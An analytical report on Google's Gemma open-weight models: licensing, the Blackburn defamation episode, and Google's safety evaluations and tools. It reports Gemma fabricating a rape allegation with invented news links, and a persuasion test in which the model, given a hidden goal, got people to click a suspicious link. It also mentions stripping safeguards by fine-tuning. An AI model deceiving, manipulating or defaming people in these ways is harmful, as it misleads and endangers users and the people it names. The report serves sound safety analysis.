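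Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, the next day about a second case. When asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma had made up an allegation, placed it in a 1987 election campaign (her campaign was in 1998) and supplied links to news articles that did not exist. She called this defamation, accused Google's models of consistent bias against conservatives and told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it. Her two examples cannot establish such a bias, because that would require a comparison with what Gemma writes about other politicians.

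On 31 October, Google announced on X that it had ended access to Gemma in AI Studio. In the statement, quoted by VentureBeat, Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, although the site requires users to attest that they are developers. Google said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool and wanted to "prevent this confusion". eWeek's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Defamation Claim* (2025) linked the removal to Blackburn's letter, and the timing makes the connection likely. Google did not tell VentureBeat whether it had saved existing Gemma projects on the site.

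Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote again in November. According to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), Google had replied that all large language models hallucinate and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was a sufficient remedy. She objected that Google had not contained the model, because developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She also pointed out that Gemini did not invent an allegation when asked the same question, and concluded that Google knew how to prevent the fault and had chosen not to.

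She was right about containment, as a comparison of the ways to use Gemma makes clear.

| Way of using Gemma | After 31 October 2025 | What Google could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Studio | Unavailable | End access, as it did |
| Google's API | Available | End access, or filter the answers |
| Another company's app or server | Available | Enforce the licence if the company breached it |
| A copy on the user's own computer | Available | Enforce the licence if it learned of a breach |

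Anyone who lost access through AI Studio could still download the weights and ask the model the same question. Google could have stopped offering downloads, but the terms allow other people with copies to share them. The terms also do not let Google recall a faulty model from users who have complied with them, because Google can terminate the agreement only for a breach.

Blackburn's comparison with Gemini is less convincing because Google can filter Gemini's answers on its own servers. Gemma 3 had also scored poorly on short factual questions, so false answers about people were already likely. Still, Google could have trained Gemma to decline more of these questions before releasing it.

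### Gemma 4 and the Apache 2.0 licence

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard OSI-approved licence. It also offered the two largest models in AI Studio, five months after withdrawing Gemma from the site.

Google's launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, presented the move to the Apache 2.0 licence as a response to developers, saying "You gave us feedback, and we listened." Developers had asked for the change. In *Consider using an OSI-approved license like Mistral and Phi-2*, a Hugging Face user, imone, made the request to the Gemma team, and a team member called it "an important consideration". In a companion post, also titled *Gemma 4* (2026), Google named three benefits of the release: autonomy, control and clarity. By control it meant the ability to run a model privately on your own hardware, which earlier Gemma models already offered. The new licence did improve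 clarity, because companies' lawyers already knew Apache 2.0 well.

Google did not explain in either post why it dropped restrictions it had once presented as protection against malicious users. Competition is a plausible reason, since Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen already used Apache 2.0. VentureBeat noted that Alibaba was pulling back from fully open releases of its latest models, which gave Google a chance to win over developers.

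Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called the release of Gemma 4 "a huge milestone", according to Techzine's *Google launches Gemma 4 with a broad licensing model*. In VentureBeat's view, companies could now evaluate Gemma without consulting their lawyers first.

| | Gemma Terms of Use | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Any except those in the Prohibited Use Policy | Any |
| Models trained on outputs | Restricted if meant to perform like Gemma | Unrestricted |
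| Running the model for customers on a server | Counts as distribution | Carries no duties |
| Sharing copies | Pass on the use restrictions, the terms and notices | Include the licence and existing notices, and mark changed files |
| Ending the licence | Google may terminate for any breach and require deletion | Google cannot revoke it from users who comply |

Fraud committed with Gemma 4 is still a crime, but it no longer breaches a contract with Google. The new licence also does not settle whether Gemma 4 is fully open source. According to Toscano, an open-source AI system also needs open code and data, which a licence for the weights does not provide.

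Google left its older models under the old terms, including Gemma 1, 2 and 3 and EmbeddingGemma, a small model for comparing the meanings of texts. Willison (2025) called EmbeddingGemma's licence "slightly janky". The firm with the letting-agent app could avoid those terms by fine-tuning Gemma 4 on its own letters. If it instead trained Gemma 4 to imitate its old Gemma 3 model's answers, the result would probably count as a Model Derivative, and the old restrictions would apply again.

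## Google's safety case for releasing the weights

In *Gemma*, the technical report on the first models, Google conceded that it could not prevent people from fine-tuning Gemma for malicious purposes, even though the licence had terms of use. It argued that releasing the weights was still justified.

### The argument of 2024

Google's reasoning went roughly as follows.

1. Openness helps AI research and makes it cheaper to build products, especially for new firms and independent developers.
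2. People already had access to larger and more capable systems, so Gemma would have a "negligible effect" on the overall risk from AI.
3. Google can't recall the weights or stop malicious fine-tuning, so an open model needs stricter testing than a closed one.
4. Gemma did well enough in testing that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The claim of a negligible effect is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond the harm people could already do with other tools. If a fraudster can already get fluent phishing emails from a better model, Gemma adds little. Because the claim depends on what else is available, it could be true of a dangerous model if comparable tools already existed, but false of a fairly weak model that was the first of its kind.

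Google wrote on launch day that it had tested Gemma against "a higher bar" than its proprietary models because developers have fewer ways to limit the harm from an open model. The tests it listed covered knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself to other machines and keep running).

The technical report also covers accidental harm, such as toxic language, discrimination, false statements and leaks of personal data, which Gemma's users have to filter out themselves.

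Fortune (2024) raised the risk that Gemma could make attacks on Gemini easier, because the two share some of their design. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had used open models' weights to find prompts that also defeated the safeguards of most proprietary models. The comparison with other systems leaves out this risk, which doesn't depend on Gemma having new capabilities.

### Tests of the first models

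Google filtered the training data and did red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), but the technical report gives no findings from the red teaming.

The report describes a memorization test in which Google took 10,000 documents from each part of the training data, gave the pretrained models the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether the next 50 matched the original exactly. The models reproduced training text about as often as PaLM, an older Google model. Near-copies were about 50% more common than exact ones. An automated scanner found some possible personal data in the memorized text, but none in its most sensitive category. Gemma 2's memorization rate was lower, at under 0.1%. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the scanner found no personal data in the text that Gemma 3 had memorized.

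Google's headline safety result came from people who compared two models' answers to about 400 prompts testing basic safety. Gemma 1.1 7B, a revised model, won 51.5% of the comparisons with Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct, tied 23.9% and lost 24.6%. Counting ties as half, its win rate was 63.5%. The original version, released in February, scored 58%. Both figures show only that Gemma was safer than one rival, which may not have been very safe.

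The automated benchmarks in the same report are less flattering.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Better score | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Gemma 1.1 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicity | Toxic language when continuing a text | Lower | 8.44 | 8.04 |
| Toxigen | Toxic language about minority groups | Lower | 61.77 | 38.75 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Declining to guess from a stereotype when the text gives no answer | Higher | 97.53 | 86.06 |
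| BBQ, disambiguated | Using the answer in the text even if it contradicts a stereotype | Higher | 84.45 | 85.08 |
| Winogender | Working out whom a pronoun refers to without relying on gender stereotypes | Higher | 64.3 | 57.64 |
| Winobias, first set | The same | Higher | 65.72 | 59.22 |
| Winobias, second set | The same | Higher | 84.53 | 89.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Higher | 48.54 | 45.34 |

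Each model won four of these eight tests. Google also ran two bias tests, BOLD and CrowS-Pairs, where the winner is less clear, and claimed six wins overall for Gemma.

None of these benchmarks tests whether a model would help somebody make a weapon or write malware. Google mentioned such tests in its launch-day post, but the technical report gives no results for them. Outsiders therefore could not check whether Gemma had met the higher standard, or what that standard was.

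### Later generations

Google published far more about Gemma 2, including details of its safety tests. Several were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. Others measured self-proliferation, Google's later term for autonomous replication, with tasks such as setting up a language model on a cloud server.

| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
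|---|---|---|---|
| Easier hacking challenges solved (of 76) | 34 | 28 | 62 |
| Google's own hacking challenges solved (of 13) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Hack the Box challenges solved (of 13) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-proliferation tasks completed (of 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate steps completed in those tasks (of 45) | 22 | 16 | 25 |

Gemma 2 was a clear advance on CodeGemma 7B, which had solved only 12 of the easier hacking challenges, but it still could not install a Bitcoin wallet, the simplest self-proliferation task. Google also tested Gemma 2 with multiple-choice questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and judged its knowledge to be low, but did not publish the scores.

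The persuasion tests used human volunteers. After a friendly chat with Gemma 2, 80% of participants said they felt a personal connection with it. When Google gave it a hidden goal, the model got 34% of participants to click a suspicious link, about as many as Gemini 1.5 Pro did. Google thought participants were more trusting than usual because they were in a study. Gemma 2 was poor at persuading people of false answers to factual questions, though human persuaders had some success.

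For Gemma 3, Google ran what it called a "streamlined" set of tests, reasoning that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often provides enough assurance about less capable ones. Because Gemma 3 was better at science, Google repeated the questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and again judged the model's knowledge to be low. It published no new results from hacking tests.

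This reasoning works only while Gemini, the stronger model, does badly on the dangerous tasks. If Gemini can't carry out a cyberattack, a weaker Gemma probably can't either, but if Gemini can, Google would have to test Gemma separately to find out whether it can too. As Gemini improves, the reasoning therefore rules out fewer dangers.

According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, Gemma 4 underwent "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". Google tested it without external filters and reported minimal violations of its content policies, major improvements over earlier Gemma models and few unjustified refusals. It gave no figures for these findings and no results on weapons knowledge or hacking.

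In 2024, Google promised to hold its open models to a higher safety standard than its proprietary ones. By 2026, it promised only the same standard, and the report does not explain the change. Gemini's tests may have become so much stricter that Gemma 4 was tested more strictly than Gemma 1. But Google's reason for treating open models more strictly still applies, because it can't filter or recall either model.

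### The toolkit and ShieldGemma

Google left part of the safety work to developers, and gave them the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit to help. Besides general guidance on tuning and evaluating models, it includes:

- LLM Comparator, which displays two models' answers side by side, so that a developer can see what a change has improved or broken
- a prompt debugger, for investigating how the wording of a prompt affects the answer
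- a method for training a classifier on a developer's own content policy with only a small number of examples
- ready-made safety classifiers, which label text or images as harmful or acceptable so that an application can block them.

Some of the ready-made classifiers run on Google's cloud, but ShieldGemma, released in July 2024, runs on the developer's own hardware. It is a version of Gemma 2 that checks user prompts and model responses against four policies, covering hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content.

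The developer gives ShieldGemma a text and a policy and asks whether the text violates the policy. The application doesn't need a written answer. It takes the probabilities that ShieldGemma assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next token and, with the settings Google used in its tests, calculates

harm score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 60% and "No" 20%, with the remaining 20% spread over other tokens, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The developer chooses the score at which to block a text. An app for children might block anything above 0.3, even though this would also block some harmless messages, while a tool for crime novelists might block only texts above 0.9.

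ShieldGemma comes in three sizes. Google recommends the 2B for checking text while a user waits, and the slower but more accurate 9B and 27B when speed matters less. Google compared classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. The area summarises both across all flagging thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1. On public benchmarks, ShieldGemma beat Meta's Llama Guard by 10.8% and another open classifier, WildGuard, by 4.3%, according to *ShieldGemma* (2024).

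Google followed ShieldGemma in 2025 with a 4B-parameter image classifier built on Gemma 3. According to *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google trained it partly on generated images designed to be hard to classify. The classifier checks images against policies on sexually explicit, violent and dangerous content.

These tools protect people only if a developer chooses to run them. Gemma works without ShieldGemma, and anyone who wants harmful output will leave it out. Honest developers may skip it too, because running a 2B classifier beside a 2B chatbot roughly doubles the memory an app needs. ShieldGemma also doesn't catch every fault. A polite letter from the letting agents' app that falsely accused a tenant of theft might break none of the four policies. Some of the false claims about real people that preceded Gemma's removal from AI Studio might not break them either.

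### Gemma Scope and the benefits of openness

The best evidence for the research benefits of open weights comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. As it runs, a language model represents each token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A single number rarely has an obvious meaning, because the model may spread one concept over many numbers and use each number for several concepts.

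Gemma Scope, which Google released alongside ShieldGemma, is a set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that approximates the list of numbers, x, as a sum

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a fixed starting point, each d is a pattern that the autoencoder has learned, and each f is the strength of that pattern in the current text. There are many more patterns than numbers in x, but training pushes the autoencoder to use only a few at a time. Researchers can guess what a pattern stands for by looking at the texts where it is strong. One pattern might stand for legal language and another for errors in computer code.

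A researcher can test such a guess by changing the pattern's strength while Gemma is running and checking whether the output changes as expected. If strengthening the supposed legal pattern makes Gemma write like a lawyer, the guess was probably right. But the approximation always loses something, so a researcher who finds no pattern for deception, for example, can't conclude that the model never deceives.

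Experiments like these require the weights, and most university groups could not afford to train a comparable model and its autoencoders. Google also put demonstrations on Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore the patterns without writing code.

Gemma Scope doesn't show that Google had to release the weights to everyone, because Google's own staff built the tool and the company could have given approved researchers private access to the models. Google said in 2024 that it might consider staged releases or other forms of access for more capable models. But approved access would have excluded many students and small laboratories and done little for developers who want to put Gemma in their products, so the full benefits that Google described require public weights.

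### How well the safeguards hold

The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that people could remove the safeguards from Meta's and Google's open models within minutes, although the test it timed was on Meta's (reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). Google replied that this was "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it tests its own rigorously before release. The reply is consistent with Google's 2024 admission that it could not prevent malicious fine-tuning. Gemma's trained refusals therefore protect ordinary users from accidents but do little against someone who wants to misuse the model.

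In March 2025, Google wrote in the Gemma 3 report that it had not yet received any reports of malicious use. The newspaper's findings don't contradict this, because they concern what altered models will answer, not harm that anyone has done with them. Still, Google's statement is weak evidence of safety, because a copy of Gemma on a criminal's computer sends nothing to Google, and the victim of a scam can rarely tell which model wrote the message. The Gemma 4 report doesn't repeat the statement.

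If refusals are easy to remove, a model's knowledge and abilities matter more than its refusals, so the results on weapons knowledge and hacking are more important to Google's case than the 63.5% win rate. But Google ran those tests on its instruction-tuned models, which can look less capable than they are if they refuse during a test. A stronger test would remove Gemma's refusals and fine-tune it on the dangerous subject before measuring what it can do.

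Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. The Irish Times noted that OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data for its open gpt-oss models. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that this might leave a model with too little knowledge to recognise malicious requests. Someone with the weights could fine-tune the missing knowledge back in, but would need the right data and more skill than it takes to remove refusals.

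### Whether the marginal-risk argument still holds

Google's argument from marginal risk improved after the first release. In February 2024, Google compared Gemma with larger systems in general, many of which were closed and had filters. For Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, it pointed to larger open models, a fairer comparison because their developers can't control how people use them either. The Gemma 4 report doesn't make this argument, although the evidence for it was stronger by then. In the June 2026 Arena ranking that the report reproduces, at least seven open-weight models scored above Gemma 4 31B.

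All seven came from Chinese developers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States. Hall noted in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the popularity of these models also shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. Even if Google had kept Gemma 4 private, a capable attacker would have had plenty of other models to use.

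A less capable attacker might not use the seven larger models, which have between 744 billion and 1.6 trillion weights. Even at four bits per weight, the smallest of them needs about 372 GB of memory, while a quantized Gemma 4 31B needs 19.2 GB and fits on a single high-end graphics card. People can rent access to the larger models, but then another company can see and log what they do. Gemma should therefore be compared with other models that run privately on cheap hardware, and its lead over those is larger. In the June 2026 ranking, Gemma 4 31B was the best open model that uses all its weights for every token, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B also outscored some far larger models. The ranking is based on Arena votes, which are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

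This argument has a further problem if every developer relies on it. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model 5% more capable than the best open model so far. Each can truthfully say that its own release changes little, but the tenth model is 63% more capable than the best open model at the start, and no developer has had to justify the whole increase. The baseline for comparison can only rise, because no one can recall released weights.

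The argument is sound for a developer whose model is no more useful to an attacker than those already available to the same people, but it can't justify the release that first makes a dangerous ability available. To guard against such a release, a developer needs to set a level of danger above which it keeps the weights private whatever its competitors do. Meta has such a rule, according to a person close to the company quoted by The Irish Times, and doesn't release models it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce the danger.

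In September 2026, Google withheld the closed model Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful, from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Google can widen access to Argon gradually and reverse course if something goes wrong, which it can't do with Gemma. Small open models can catch up quickly. Gemma 2 27B solved more of the easier hacking challenges than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, only months after Google had begun selling access to Ultra. A future Gemma may well reach Argon's level. In the Gemma 4 report, Google promises to share models only when it is confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks, but it doesn't name any ability that would lead it to keep the weights private.
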